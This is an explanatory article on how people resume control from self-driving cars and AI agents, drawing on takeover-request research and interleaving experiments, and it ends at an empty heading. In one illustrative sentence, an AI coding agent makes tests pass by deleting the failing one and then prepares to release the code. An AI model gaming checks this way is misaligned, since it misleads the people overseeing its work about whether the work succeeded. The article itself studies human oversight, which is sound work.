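# Interleaving or sequential switching: how people take control back from AI agents, and what driving research can tell us

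## Taking control back from a car and from an AI agent

Many automated systems still need a person some of the time. A car that drives itself on the motorway may ask its driver to steer again when it reaches roadworks. An AI agent (an AI system that carries out a task by taking many actions on its own, such as running commands or operating a browser) may stop partway through a job to ask its user for a decision. In both cases, someone who has been busy with something else has to take back control of a process that continued without them.

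Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have found that when a car alerts drivers to take over, some look up at the road, go back to their email, and look up again before taking the wheel. In 2019, Janssen, Iqbal and colleagues built this pattern into a theory of takeovers in their paper *Interrupted by my car?* and called it interleaving, which means going back and forth between two tasks, with one in focus at a time, before settling on one. Other drivers put the email away once and then drive, which is sequential switching. When drivers take control also depends on how much time the car gives them. People who supervise AI agents seem to face the same problem. Research on them is much newer, so the driving findings would be useful if they carried over, but whether they do is an open question.

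### Cars that ask for their driver back

SAE International, an engineering body, sorts automated driving into numbered levels. *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) explains that the levels differ mainly in whether the driver or the car steers, controls speed and watches the road. At level 1, the car controls either the steering or the speed. At level 2, it controls both, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. At level 3, called conditional automation, the driver may stop watching but must take over when the car signals them to. A level 4 car, such as a robotaxi, can drive without a driver to fall back on, but only in the conditions its makers designed it for. A level 5 car could do so anywhere.

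Level 3 is the level to compare with AI agents, because the driver is allowed to do something else but still has to come back. A takeover request is the car's signal that the driver must resume driving, and a non-driving task is whatever the driver does in the meantime. According to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026), BMW's Personal Pilot L3 steers and keeps its speed and distance on motorways at up to 60 km/h, while the driver, who might be reading email, stays ready to step in. A level 2 system can look more impressive from outside but require more of the driver. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is at level 2, and according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips*, the driver remains responsible at all times.

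In late 2026 it is hard to find a level 3 car to buy. Mercedes-Benz had offered its level 3 system, Drive Pilot, since 2021, and brought it to the United States in late 2023, where it had no level 3 rival. *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* (Dnistran, 2026) reported in January that Mercedes was pausing it. American owners could use it only on certain stretches of highway in Nevada and California, by day, in good weather and at up to 40 miles an hour, for $2,500 a year. In November, *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reported that BMW had left level 3 off its facelifted 7 Series because of weak demand, but was still developing it. The level 2 system that BMW chose instead works at up to 130 km/h, so it helps with much more of the journey, and it costs far less than the €6,000 that BMW charged for level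 3. Drivers can take their hands off the wheel but must keep their eyes on the road.

China has level 3 cars on public roads in pilot fleets. Its industry ministry approved two models in December 2025. One fleet started with 46 cars from Changan's Deepal brand, which Caixin Global (2025) described as open to certified drivers but not to individual consumers. The other, of Arcfox sedans, had covered more than 150,000 km by mid-October 2026 and runs on designated routes such as the expressway to Beijing's Daxing airport, according to People's Daily Online's *Chinese smart cars accelerate from test track to commercial competition* (2026). The research firm TechInsights (2026) calls these trials validation exercises, not commercial launches. Volkswagen now has a permit to test level 3 cars in the city of Hefei, but the permit doesn't allow it to sell them (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous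 driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). General Motors plans to introduce an eyes-off system on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). Because few drivers have dealt with takeover requests in everyday driving, knowledge of how people handle them has to come mainly from experiments.

The levels describe only what the driver should be doing. A driver may watch the road throughout in a level 3 car, or read email against the rules in a level 2 car. Lu and colleagues therefore classify each moment of a drive by what the driver and the automation are actually doing. The same distinction matters for AI agents, because an agent may show its user every step it takes while the user is away from the screen.

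### What an AI agent does during a run

A run begins when the user gives the agent an instruction. A coding agent then typically reads some files, changes them, runs a command to see whether the change works, and uses the result to choose its next action. It repeats this until it finishes, gets stuck or reaches an action that needs permission.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. After each instruction, the agent took around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred, and produced about 2,400 words of output. A typical session had about four instructions.

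In an ordinary session, the user gives the agent a new instruction about every ten actions, so the agent works alone less than talk of autonomous agents might suggest. But the analysis left out non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity and which presumably includes the longest unattended runs. The data also stop in April 2026, before the current models. And Anthropic counted actions and words, so the figures can't be used to work out how long users were away from the screen. Anthropic does cite tests by METR, an independent evaluator, in which leading models complete software tasks that would take a person hours. Those tests measure how big a job the agent can do alone, and the agent may take much less time than a person would.

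People who know the subject well leave the agent alone for longer. An instruction led to about five actions and 600 words of output in sessions that Anthropic's classifier rated as novice, compared with about 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions. So the expert comes back to roughly five times as much text, but is also better able to judge it.

### How control comes back

A hand-back is the event in which an automated system returns a decision, or the whole task, to a person. In a level 3 car this is the takeover request. An AI agent can hand back in several ways:

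- It asks permission for an action, such as deleting a folder, and waits for a yes or a no.
- It asks a clarifying question, because the instruction could mean two different things.
- It stalls: it stops, or keeps failing at the same step, perhaps without any signal to the user.
- It finishes, and the work awaits review.

The person can also interrupt without any hand-back, because something in the output looks wrong or because they have changed their mind.

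Lu and colleagues sort changes of control in a car by who starts them, who is in control afterwards and whether the change was necessary. The same categories are useful for agents. When an agent asks for permission or clarification, the person at least knows that it needs something. A stall is harder because the person has to step in without being told, like a driver who has to notice that the automation can't handle the situation.

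Users have some control over how often an agent checks in with them. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined 22 agent systems and found some that let users write rules about when the agent must ask first. The coding tool Cursor also has a setting that lets the agent approve its own actions. With fewer prompts, the agent works longer without the user. On sensitive sites, such as a bank's, some agents instead require the user to watch directly. Feng and colleagues compare this "watch mode" to the supervision that Tesla's system requires. In driving terms, such an agent drops from roughly level 3 to roughly level 2 in the middle of a run.

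A person who comes back to the agent can also do different things. They can approve a proposed action, redirect the agent by changing the instruction while it keeps doing the work, or take over and do the work themselves, for instance by typing into the browser window the agent had been operating. Feng and colleagues distinguish takeover from interruption, which only pauses or stops the agent. Because the agent may be halfway through an action when it is stopped, designers have to decide whether it aborts at once or finishes the step.

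After a takeover request in a car, the driver has to steer, whereas users of coding agents seem mostly to redirect the agent. In Anthropic's sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only about 20% of the decisions about how to do it, so they generally left the execution to the agent even after they came back. Redirecting also happens in cars. Janssen and colleagues imagine a driver who notices heavy rain, looks up from an email, sets the cruise control to keep a longer gap, watches for a while and goes back to the email. But in the experiments on takeover requests, drivers have to do the driving themselves.

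To approve, redirect or take over sensibly, a person first needs situation awareness, which means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A driver near roadworks sees the cones, understands that the lane is ending and expects the lorry alongside to hold its speed. An agent's user might see that all the software tests now pass, understand that they pass because the agent deleted the one that was failing, and anticipate that the agent is about to release the code. A user who saw only that the tests pass would think the work was going well.

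Situation awareness declines when people stop watching. Lu and colleagues represent the driver's monitoring as a number from 0, for someone asleep at the wheel, to 1, for someone who watches actively and knows what is happening. Janssen and colleagues cite a 2014 review by Joost de Winter and others, which found that as automation increases, drivers distract themselves more, know less about the traffic around them and respond later to critical events. Drivers can almost immediately press the button that takes back control, but they need longer to rebuild awareness. If they press it first, they will be steering before they understand what is happening around them.

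### The argument for carrying the findings over

The time budget is the time between the first request to take over and the moment the person must be in control. The takeover time is how long the person actually takes to assume control after that first request.

Janssen and colleagues show why the time budget matters with two invented scenarios. In both, a driver is answering email in a level 3 car that is approaching roadworks. In the first, the car gives a pre-alert, an early warning that it will need the driver soon, 30 seconds in advance. The driver looks up, sees that there is time, finishes the last two sentences while glancing occasionally at the road, sends the email and takes control without trouble. In the second, the warning comes only 10 seconds ahead. The driver drops the tablet, grabs control, struggles to stay in the lane, fails to notice a merge and nearly crashes. The driver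 also takes longer to resume the email afterwards, because it has to be reread from the top.

Janssen and colleagues were writing about cars, but their account might also apply to AI agents. The argument that it does has four premises, which are this reference's reconstruction.

1. Drivers with time to spare interleave before taking control, and the time allowed shifts when they take it.
2. This comes from how people switch tasks in general.
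3. A person called back by an AI agent is in a relevantly similar position.
4. The same stages and timings can therefore predict how people return to oversight, and guide its design.

Experiments can settle premise 1, at least for the drivers and the simulated or real roads that researchers have tested. Premise 2 is weaker than it looks. It has some support, because Janssen and colleagues adapted their ten-stage framework from a general account of interruptions that Deborah Boehm-Davis and Roger Remington published in 2009. But in that account, people mostly go through the stages in order, once each. Janssen and colleagues added the going back and forth for automated cars, because they suspected that drivers would repeat some stages. Interleaving may be a general habit that the older account understated, or it may be partly due to driving, where a glance at the road takes little effort and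 a mistake can do serious harm.

The words "relevantly similar" leave the most room for disagreement. The driver and the agent's user have both been doing something else, and both have probably lost some awareness of the process they are coming back to. But the driver has limited time to respond, because the roadworks keep getting closer. An agent that has asked for permission will often wait. Another agent may still be running commands while its user tries to work out what it has done, which puts that user much closer to the driver's position. Premise 3 can support the argument only if the two situations are alike in whatever makes people interleave and whatever sets their timing, and this could be true of only some hand-backs.

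Premise 4 makes two claims, and one could be true without the other. People might go through the same stages as drivers when they return to an agent, but take minutes instead of seconds. In that case, a designer could borrow the pre-alert from cars but would have to find out separately how early to give it.

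## Two models of moving from one task to another

Premise 2 is that interleaving comes from how people switch tasks in general. Older accounts of interruption seem to be evidence against it, because they mostly describe a single orderly move from one task to another.

### Sequential switching

In sequential switching, a person leaves one task once and then starts the other. Someone writing a report hears the phone ring, stops typing, puts the report aside, talks, hangs up, finds their place and types again. Boehm-Davis and Remington's account mostly follows this fixed order. *Managing Interruptions to Improve Diagnostic Decision-Making*, which is about doctors interrupted during a diagnosis, has a stricter rule that nobody can resume the original task until the interruption is over.

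That rule fits laboratory experiments better than ordinary life. In a typical experiment, the interrupting task ends after a set time or step, and the software may lock participants out of the original task until then. This restriction is useful because, as Altmann and Trafton (2002) point out in *Memory for goals*, people who can choose when to switch often work around an interruption, which hides the effect that the researcher wants to measure. They cite a 1998 study by McFarlane in which people did better on the original task when they controlled the timing, presumably because they could interleave.

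So the fixed order in the older accounts may partly reflect what the experiments allowed participants to do. If people interleave whenever nothing stops them, premise 2 is more plausible than those accounts suggest. But an experiment that prevents people from going back to the earlier task can't show how often they would have done so.

### Ten stages from the email to the road and back

Janssen and colleagues start with a driver who is busy with a non-driving task while the car drives itself. They call this stage 0. Ten stages follow:

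1. The car alerts the driver, or the driver decides unprompted to attend to the road, which is a self-interruption.
2. The driver disengages from the non-driving task for the first time.
3. The driver orients, which means looking at the road and the car and starting to understand the situation.
4. The driver suspends the non-driving task and won't return to it until the driving is done.
5. The driver takes physical control, or gives the car whatever input it needs.
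6. The driver drives, or contributes to the driving.
7. The driver stops contributing, and the car drives itself again.
8. The driver disengages from the traffic.
9. The driver orients to the non-driving task, for instance by finding the right place in an email.
10. The driver resumes the non-driving task.

Drivers can interleave the two tasks between stages 2 and 5, as they shift to driving, and again between stages 7 and 10, as they return to the other task.

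A driver who has disengaged from an email may still look down and write another line before suspending it. In the master's thesis *An Integrative Model of Drivers' Take-over Time in Semi-Automated Driving*, which combines results from many takeover experiments, Praetorius explains how to tell disengaging from suspending with an eye-tracker. Disengaging (stage 2) is the first gaze away from the non-driving task after the alert. Stage 3 starts with the first gaze at the road. Suspending (stage 4) is the last gaze away from the non-driving task before the driver takes control. In stage 5, the driver switches off the automation by pressing a button or by using the wheel or pedals.

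The interval from stage 3 to stage 5 is the orientation time. A driver who interleaves spends some of that interval on the email, so a long orientation time doesn't prove that the driver studied the road carefully.

Janssen and colleagues arrived at these stages by making three changes to the older framework. They labelled stages 0 and 6 and allowed for self-interruption, marked the two periods of interleaving, and stopped calling the tasks "primary" and "secondary". Research on distracted driving usually treats driving as the primary task and the phone call as the interruption. But if someone is writing an email in a car that has been driving itself for an hour, the email is the original task and driving interrupts it. Calling driving "secondary" would still be odd, because it can kill people. Janssen and colleagues prefer plain descriptions such as "time-sensitive" and "safety-critical".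 These terms also work when an AI agent interrupts someone writing a report to ask for permission to delete a database.

The stages after driving differ from the stages before it. Before taking control, the driver must prepare enough to drive safely. After giving control back, the driver has no such deadline but may not yet trust the car, and so may watch it for a while. In a classic interruption experiment, the interrupting task disappears when it ends, but the road stays in view, and the driver can keep looking at it while returning to the email. Stage 9 can therefore begin before stage 8 is complete. The longer the driver watches, the more of the original task they forget. A driver who missed the signal that the car was back in control might even think they were still driving.

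In Janssen and colleagues' framework, stages can overlap, change order or be skipped. For example, a driver who takes over because of something they have just seen may need very little orientation. This flexibility makes the framework realistic but hard to refute, because almost any sequence of glances fits it. To test it, researchers need more specific predictions, for example that drivers with more time will return to the email more often. Later driving experiments have looked at how drivers divide their attention after an alert.

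The stages are also useful because something that speeds up one may do little for another. *Predicting Human Interleaving Time in Semi-Automated Vehicles* (Janssen, Praetorius and Borst, 2023) uses published takeover data to estimate how long drivers take to reach each stage. Its first results suggest that alerts using two senses at once mostly speed up the early stages. So a louder or brighter alert might make drivers look up sooner without making them ready much sooner.

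### The roadworks again, stage by stage

In the roadworks example with the 30-second pre-alert, the driver's first look up from the email covers stages 2 and 3. The driver then returns to the email, which a strict sequence does not allow. The driver reaches stage 4 only when they send the email, but still reaches stage 5 early enough to settle into a stable position before the lanes merge.

After the roadworks, the driver hands control back to the car but keeps checking the road while putting the tablet on their lap and opening the email program, so stages 8 and 9 overlap. Resuming is quick because the driver can start a new email.

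With a 10-second warning, the same driver goes through stages 1 to 5 once each and in order, which is sequential switching. The short stage 3 explains why the driver missed the merge, and suspending the email mid-sentence explains why they were slow to return to it. So the framework includes sequential switching as one possible outcome. Interleaving and sequential switching are patterns of behaviour, and one person can show both on the same day.

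The two scenarios aren't quite comparable. In the first, the roadworks are 3 km away, or about 90 seconds at 120 km/h, so the driver seems to have more time than the 30 seconds given. The example explains the stages well, but a designer can't conclude from it that 30 seconds is enough.

It does help with conflicting advice about how long an interruption should be. Research on memory favours short interruptions, because people forget less of the original task, but longer ones are safer because drivers need time to gain stable control. Janssen and colleagues suggest lengthening stages 1 to 4. Someone who has had time to finish a sentence and look around can drive well as soon as they take over, and may not need to drive for as long.

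### How a goal fades

Both models need an explanation of why leaving a task is disruptive. Altmann and Trafton's theory of goal activation provides one. It defines a goal as a mental representation of an intention, such as the intention to finish a sentence.

Some earlier theories treated goals as a stack of plates. A new goal went on top, and when the person had achieved it, the goal underneath was available again, as good as new. Altmann and Trafton argue that goals are ordinary memories instead. They fade with time and compete with each other, and the most active one directs what the person does. A goal's activation, m, is

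m = ln(n / √T)

where n is the number of times the person has brought the goal to mind and T is the goal's age. Altmann and Trafton assume that someone who concentrates on a goal can bring it to mind once every tenth of a second. In the calculation below, T counts the same tenths of a second. When activation falls below zero, the person can't retrieve the goal without a reminder.

Suppose a driver spends 1.5 seconds memorizing how an email should end. Both n and T are then 15, and activation is ln(15 / √15), or about 1.35. The driver then turns to the road. At 22.5 seconds from the start, T is 225 and activation is ln(15 / √225), which is zero. By 30 seconds, activation is below zero and the driver has forgotten how the email should end.

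If the driver glances back at the email for half a second at a time while the goal is still retrievable, each glance adds five to n.

| Glances back at the email | n | Activation at 30 seconds | Age at which activation reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | −0.14 | 22.5 seconds |
| 1 | 20 | 0.14 | 40 seconds |
| 2 | 25 | 0.37 | 62.5 seconds |
| 3 | 30 | 0.55 | 90 seconds |

Three glances take only 1.5 seconds in total, but the goal lasts four times as long. The times are only illustrative. The short formula assumes the person recalls the goal at even intervals throughout its life, whereas the full equation gives more weight to recent recalls.

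This formula gives a curve that is steep at first and then flattens, not the exponential decay that Janssen and colleagues describe. Activation falls by about 0.69 whenever the goal's age quadruples, so a goal loses as much between one minute and four as between 15 minutes and an hour. The slower decay later on would help people who leave an AI agent alone for a long time. According to the formula, about 19 seconds of attention would keep a goal retrievable for an hour. But Altmann and Trafton studied goals that people set aside for seconds, so there is little reason to trust the formula over an hour of other work.

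To direct behaviour, a goal's activation must be above zero and also higher than that of its strongest competitor. Altmann and Trafton tested this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move disks between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Players must keep setting goals aside because they have to clear the smaller disks before they can move a large one. A new goal came up about every seven seconds. About one to two seconds of attention per goal worked in the model. With half a second, the model loses the goal too early, and with three seconds, old goals stay so active that they intrude on new ones. The players took around 2.4 seconds per goal on moves that needed planning. That is long enough to attend to the goal for one to two seconds and use it to work out the next one, so the times agree with the theory, but only roughly.

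Looking back at the email, then, keeps the driver from forgetting it but also makes it compete more strongly with driving. That competition doesn't end as soon as the driver finishes the email, because in this theory a completed goal fades like any other memory. Janssen and colleagues cite a 2015 study by David Strayer and others in which drivers' reactions were still slower than normal up to 27 seconds after they finished using an in-car device. They add that other researchers should replicate the study.

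Once newer goals have pushed an old one out of mind, a person needs a cue to recall it. The cue works only if the person linked it to the goal by noticing it while the goal was still in mind. A half-written sentence on the tablet can serve as a cue if the driver looks at it before turning away. People can make this link in the gap between an alert and the interruption, such as while a phone rings. Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003), in *Preparing to resume an interrupted task*, propose that preparing during this gap makes the task easier to resume. A pre-alert lengthens the gap, which is a reason to expect it to help outside cars too.

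The theory deals with people's memory for their own intentions. It can explain why a driver loses track of an email or why an agent's user forgets what they asked for, but not how either of them learns what happened while they were away. They have no memory of that to retrieve, so the driver has to look at the traffic and the user has to read what the agent did.

Experiments support the decay account only in part. In three experiments with interruptions of up to a minute, Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis found that people were slower to resume after longer and more demanding interruptions, as the theory predicts (*The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*). *Opportune moments for task interruptions* found no significant effect of duration, but where the interruption fell in the task did matter. People lost 485 milliseconds when it came before the second subtask,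 639 before the third and 515 before the fourth.

There are also alternatives to goal activation theory. *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts* compares decay with the possibility that the mind actively inhibits a suspended goal. The theory also predicts that frequent interruptions will change performance on interrupted and uninterrupted tasks in the same direction, but *Opposite effects of interruption frequency on performance* reports changes in opposite directions. Time away from a task therefore probably explains only part of the difficulty of resuming it.

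### Why people wait for a good place to stop

Where a person stops matters because of what they are holding in mind at that point. In a 2015 paper that Janssen and colleagues draw on, Jelmer Borst, Niels Taatgen and Hedderik van Rijn explain this through the problem state, the temporary information a person needs in the middle of a task, such as the running total in a sum. People can hold only one problem state at a time, a limit called the problem-state bottleneck. If both tasks need one, the person has to store the first in memory and retrieve it later, which takes time and can go wrong. If only one task needs it, going back and forth is much less disruptive.

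This is a reason to doubt that interleaving will be equally easy in every setting. A driver can glance at an empty motorway, see that nothing has changed and still remember the next sentence of the email. Working out why an agent has rewritten three files probably needs its own problem state, which would replace the sentence the user had in mind. If so, people may find it easy to check whether an agent is waiting but hard to inspect its work in brief glances.

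A natural breakpoint is a point between subtasks where stopping causes little disruption. Janssen and colleagues give the example of phoning someone, which consists of opening the phone application, finding the person's name and choosing a number. After finding the name, a person can stop and later go straight on to the next step. If they stopped in the middle of the search, they'd have to remember where they were. Janssen and colleagues cite many experiments in which people switched at such points, and studies that linked doing so to less stress and a lower mental workload. Waiting for a breakpoint is therefore often sensible, but tasks without a clear goal may have no natural breakpoints.

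People sometimes also stay with a task when they should switch to a more urgent one, which psychologists call cognitive lock-up. Janssen and colleagues cite cases of it from outside driving. At first it can look exactly like waiting for a breakpoint, since in both cases the person hears the alert and carries on typing. Whether the delay is reasonable depends on how much time there is. A driver who must take over in 30 seconds has time to write two more sentences, but writing them with only 10 seconds available would be a dangerous case of lock-up.

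To choose well, people need to know roughly how much time they have. A driver can glance at the road to judge whether to leave the email until later, which may be one of the main benefits of interleaving. An alert that gave the remaining time might provide some of the same benefit without the glance.

### Some hard cases

Suppose a driver hears the alert, looks up at the road, looks down at the email once more and then takes the wheel. Even this single return to the email makes the switch interleaved, because the driver's first and last looks away from the email happened at different times.

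An eye-tracker might record the same pattern for a driver who looked down only to put the tablet somewhere safe, even though that driver did no more work on the email and switched only once. Recording what people type or touch would help, but it would miss a driver who reread a line without touching anything. The measured share of drivers who interleave will therefore depend somewhat on what the researchers count as a return to the email.

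Another driver hears the alert, finishes a paragraph of an email without looking up, puts the tablet away and turns to the road. This is sequential switching, however long the paragraph took, because the driver waited for a natural breakpoint and left the email only once. In Boehm-Davis and Remington's account, people orient to the new task before they suspend the old one, but this driver did the reverse. Sequential switching is therefore better defined by how many times a person leaves the original task than by the order of the stages.

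A slow response is therefore not evidence of interleaving. A user who answers an agent's permission request after four minutes may have gone back and forth between the agent and their own work, finished a paragraph first, or not noticed the request at first. Researchers can't tell which happened from a log that records only the times of the request and the answer.

### Checking before the request

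It is harder to classify a driver who looks up every minute or so while the car is driving itself, without a takeover request. In the framework, this driver is still in stage 0. Janssen and colleagues think such checks are desirable because the driver may have to take over later. They also note that researchers call self-interruption "discretionary task interleaving", so "interleaving" can cover both checking before a request and going back and forth between tasks after one. It is clearer to call the first "periodic checking" and keep "interleaving" for the second.

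Researchers can identify the start of a transition much more clearly when the car or agent requests a takeover than when the person initiates it. A driver who looks up from an email, sees a clear road and returns to the email has made a check. If the driver sees heavy rain instead and decides to act, the same look becomes the self-interruption that starts a transition. Even the driver can't know beforehand whether a look will be a check or the start of a transition.

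Different factors also determine the timing of the two behaviours. After a request, people know they are needed and can weigh the time left against what remains of their own task. Before a request, they have to decide how long they can safely go without checking the system, which should depend on how quickly things can go wrong and how much they trust it.

John Senders and colleagues studied a version of that decision in 1967. Their drivers wore a visor that blocked the view of the road until they pressed a button, and the researchers measured how soon drivers pressed it as the road became more demanding. The drivers were controlling the car themselves, so the results don't transfer directly to a self-driving car, and even less directly to an AI agent. But this kind of experiment would suit studying how people periodically check an agent better than a takeover experiment would.

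Checking can also change what happens after a request. Janssen and colleagues expect a driver who has been following the traffic to need little further orientation, so disengaging and suspending may happen almost together. A person who checks often may therefore have less reason to interleave later. For example, a user might open an agent's window every few minutes and then, when a permission request arrives, put their own work aside and answer at once. This user has checked periodically but switched sequentially. A study that counted every move between the two windows as interleaving would misclassify this sequential switch.

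## What drivers did when asked to take over

The first half of premise 1 is that drivers with time to spare interleave before they take control. Three simulator experiments have tested this directly, and in all three, drivers were more likely to interleave when they had more time. But with a budget of 30 seconds, drivers interleaved in four out of five takeovers in one experiment and in about one out of nine in another.

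### Twenty questions at the wheel

*How Will Drivers Take Back Control in Automated Vehicles?* (Nagaraju, Ansah and colleagues, 2021) reports the first test of the ten-stage framework. Janssen, who had proposed the framework, was a co-author. The participants were 19 University of New Hampshire students aged 18 to 22, who took part for course credit. Six had no driving licence.

The students sat in front of three monitors with a gaming wheel and pedals, and drove along an empty single-lane country road in a commercial driving game. After 65 seconds the car drove itself for 100 seconds, and the student turned to a laptop next to the monitors to play twenty questions with the experimenter by typed message. The student tried to work out which of 18 household objects the experimenter had in mind by asking yes-or-no questions, for instance about which room it belonged in.

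The pre-alert was a beep and a voice announcing "there is a narrow road and merging ahead". It came 15 or 30 seconds before the time ran out, depending on the time budget. With 8 seconds left, an emergency alert told anyone still playing to take over. Students took control by pressing the space bar. If they hadn't done so by the end, the game switched to manual driving anyway. Each student faced three requests with each budget. Some recordings were lost, which left 110 takeovers, 55 for each budget.

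An eye-tracker recorded where the students looked, and software logged what they typed. Nagaraju and colleagues counted a takeover as interleaved if the student looked at the driving screens and afterwards glanced at the laptop or typed in the game. They counted it as suspension, their term for sequential switching, if the student had finished with the game before first looking at the driving screens.

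Students interleaved in 71 of the 110 takeovers (64.5%). They did so in 49% of takeovers (27) when they had 15 seconds to take over and 80% (44) when they had 30 seconds, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001). Takeovers took an average of 9.82 seconds with the shorter budget and 19.2 seconds with the longer one, about 65% of the available time in both cases. Interleaved takeovers took longer when the budget was longer, but sequential ones took about the same time with either budget.

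In 19 of the 110 takeovers, the student never pressed the space bar, and the car handed over control when the time ran out. On a real road, the driver might not have had their hands on the wheel when this happened.

Nagaraju and colleagues also recorded what happened to the game after the pre-alert:

| What the student did | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped playing at once | 19 | 12 |
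| Played on but did not finish the game | 29 | 19 |
| Finished the game and stopped | 7 | 13 |
| Finished the game and began another | 0 | 11 |

These counts don't quite fit the statement by Nagaraju and colleagues that sequential switchers took control immediately after the request. When students had 15 seconds, they kept playing after the alert in 36 takeovers but interleaved in only 27. So in at least nine takeovers, a student switched sequentially but not immediately, because they kept playing after the alert and didn't look at the road until they had finished with the game.

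The 11 new games are the most surprising result, because the end of a game is a natural breakpoint for switching to driving. Eight of the 19 students began another game at least once. Nagaraju and colleagues take this as a warning that drivers may put the game first and treat driving as the interruption. The result may be less alarming than that, because a student who finished a game soon after the pre-alert could have had 20 seconds left, enough for another question or two. The students had to estimate the time themselves, because the pre-alert described the road ahead without giving a number of seconds. Nagaraju and colleagues did not report how much time remained when the new games began, so some of these cases may still have been cognitive lock-up.

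### Texting, and twenty questions again

*Text a Bit Longer or Drive Now?* (Ch, Fortier and colleagues, 2024) reports two more experiments by most of the same researchers. Each had 24 licensed drivers, in their mid-twenties on average. The simulator was more realistic, with a moving seat and a working instrument panel. The road was a straight two-lane highway, and the only other vehicle was a car ahead travelling at a constant 105 km/h. While the simulated car drove itself for a minute at a time, participants used a smartphone, which the researchers asked them to hold in front of the steering wheel.

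Drivers had 10 or 30 seconds to take over. In the 30-second condition, a voice told them to take over within the next 30 seconds, and a final alert followed 20 seconds later. In the 10-second condition, they heard only the final alert.

In the texting experiment, participants answered questions that called for different kinds of thinking: reading a short news article, recalling a personal fact such as the surname of their first boss, or giving directions from home to a restaurant. Across 412 takeovers, the estimated probability of interleaving was 3% with 10 seconds and 11% with 30. The kind of question made no detectable difference, but interleaving was so rare that the experiment could detect only large effects. Going by the published standard errors, one kind of question would have had to raise the odds of interleaving more than fourfold over another for the difference to stand out from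 chance. The result is therefore only weak evidence against the problem-state bottleneck, even though composing directions should take up more working memory than recalling a name.

In the other experiment, Ch and colleagues used twenty questions again, this time on the phone and with animals or with fruit and vegetables as the answers. Before each drive, they told participants to prioritize either driving or the game, but offered no reward for complying. This experiment yielded 259 takeovers.

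They published the results as logits. A logit, x, is the natural logarithm of the odds, and it converts to a probability, p, by the formula

p = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

For drivers told to put driving first and given 10 seconds, x is −2.99. Being told to put the game first adds 1.63, and having 30 seconds adds 2.83. When both apply, 1.71 is subtracted. For drivers told to put the game first and given 30 seconds, x is therefore −2.99 + 1.63 + 2.83 − 1.71, or −0.24, which gives a probability of 44%.

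The table converts the other combinations in the same way and puts them beside the earlier results.

| Experiment | Short budget | Long budget (30 seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Nagaraju and colleagues, game | 49% (15 seconds) | 80% |
| Ch and colleagues, texting | 3% (10 seconds) | 11% |
| Ch and colleagues, game, driving first | 5% (10 seconds) | 46% |
| Ch and colleagues, game, game first | 20% (10 seconds) | 44% |

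Which task drivers were told to put first mattered only when time was short. With 10 seconds, drivers told to put the game first were about four times as likely to interleave as those told to put driving first. With 30 seconds, the instruction made almost no difference, presumably because there was time for both tasks. The instruction affected how drivers switched more than when, since it had no significant effect on takeover time. However, drivers told to put the game first held their speed less steadily afterwards.

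Ch and colleagues also found that participants who had already asked three or more questions when the request came were more likely to finish the game before taking over than those who had asked only one or two. Participants who were between games tended to take over without starting a new one. Nagaraju and colleagues had seen some of their students eager for another game, but this was not typical of the later participants.

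### Why the rates differ so much

In every row of the table, drivers were more likely to interleave when they had more time, so the direction of the effect replicated. The rate of interleaving did not replicate. Even with the same game and the same 30 seconds, it fell from 80% to about 45%, and with texting it was only 11%.

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap between texting and twenty questions. In twenty questions, the player has to wait for a reply after sending each question, which is a convenient time to glance at the road. The texting questions came from survey software, so participants never had to wait for another person and may have seen no reason to look up until they had finished. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the two 2024 experiments used different participants, which could also account for some of the gap.

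The researchers also counted interleaving differently. In 2021, Nagaraju and colleagues used both gaze and typing. In 2024, Ch and colleagues used gaze alone, and counted interleaving only if the driver looked at the road and then back at the phone. If a driver looks up at the road while typing the last few letters of a question and never looks back down, this is interleaving under the 2021 rule but sequential switching under the 2024 rule. The 2024 rule therefore gives lower rates of interleaving for the same behaviour, though it is hard to say how much lower.

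In the 2021 experiment, both time budgets came with the same two alerts and only the gap between them changed, so the time allowed is the most likely cause of the difference. In the 2024 experiments, drivers with 30 seconds first heard an early alert that they had half a minute, while drivers with 10 seconds heard only the command to take over. Some of the difference between 3% and 11%, or between 5% and 46%, may therefore come from the early alert and not from the extra 20 seconds. But the missing alert can't explain why the rates at 30 seconds differ between experiments, because all three included an early alert in that condition.

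The percentages were also calculated differently. The 2021 figures are shares of takeovers, while the 2024 figures are statistical estimates for a typical participant. If a few people interleave often and most hardly ever do, the typical participant's probability will be lower than the overall share. So the real gap between the experiments is probably somewhat smaller than it appears in the table.

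Drivers may interleave more when they have more time because they know they have longer and plan differently, or simply because a longer transition contains more moments at which they could look back. In the 2021 experiment, 49% of students interleaved in takeovers that lasted 9.82 seconds on average. If the chance of going back to the game were constant from second to second, roughly 73% would interleave in takeovers lasting 19.2 seconds. The observed figure was 80%, so the additional moments to look back could explain most of the effect.

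The extra time alone can't explain the behaviour of the drivers whom Ch and colleagues told to put driving first. Tripling the length of their takeovers would raise a 5% chance to only about 14%, but the estimate at 30 seconds was 46%. These drivers seem to have held back from the game when they had 10 seconds and relaxed when they had 30, though the missing early alert may have contributed.

A designer therefore can't take a single rate of interleaving from this work, even for cars. The experiments do support the claims that some drivers interleave, that more do so when they have more time, and that the other task makes a large difference. All three experiments come from one group of researchers working mainly with young adults, so results from other research groups are especially valuable as evidence.

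### Results from other groups

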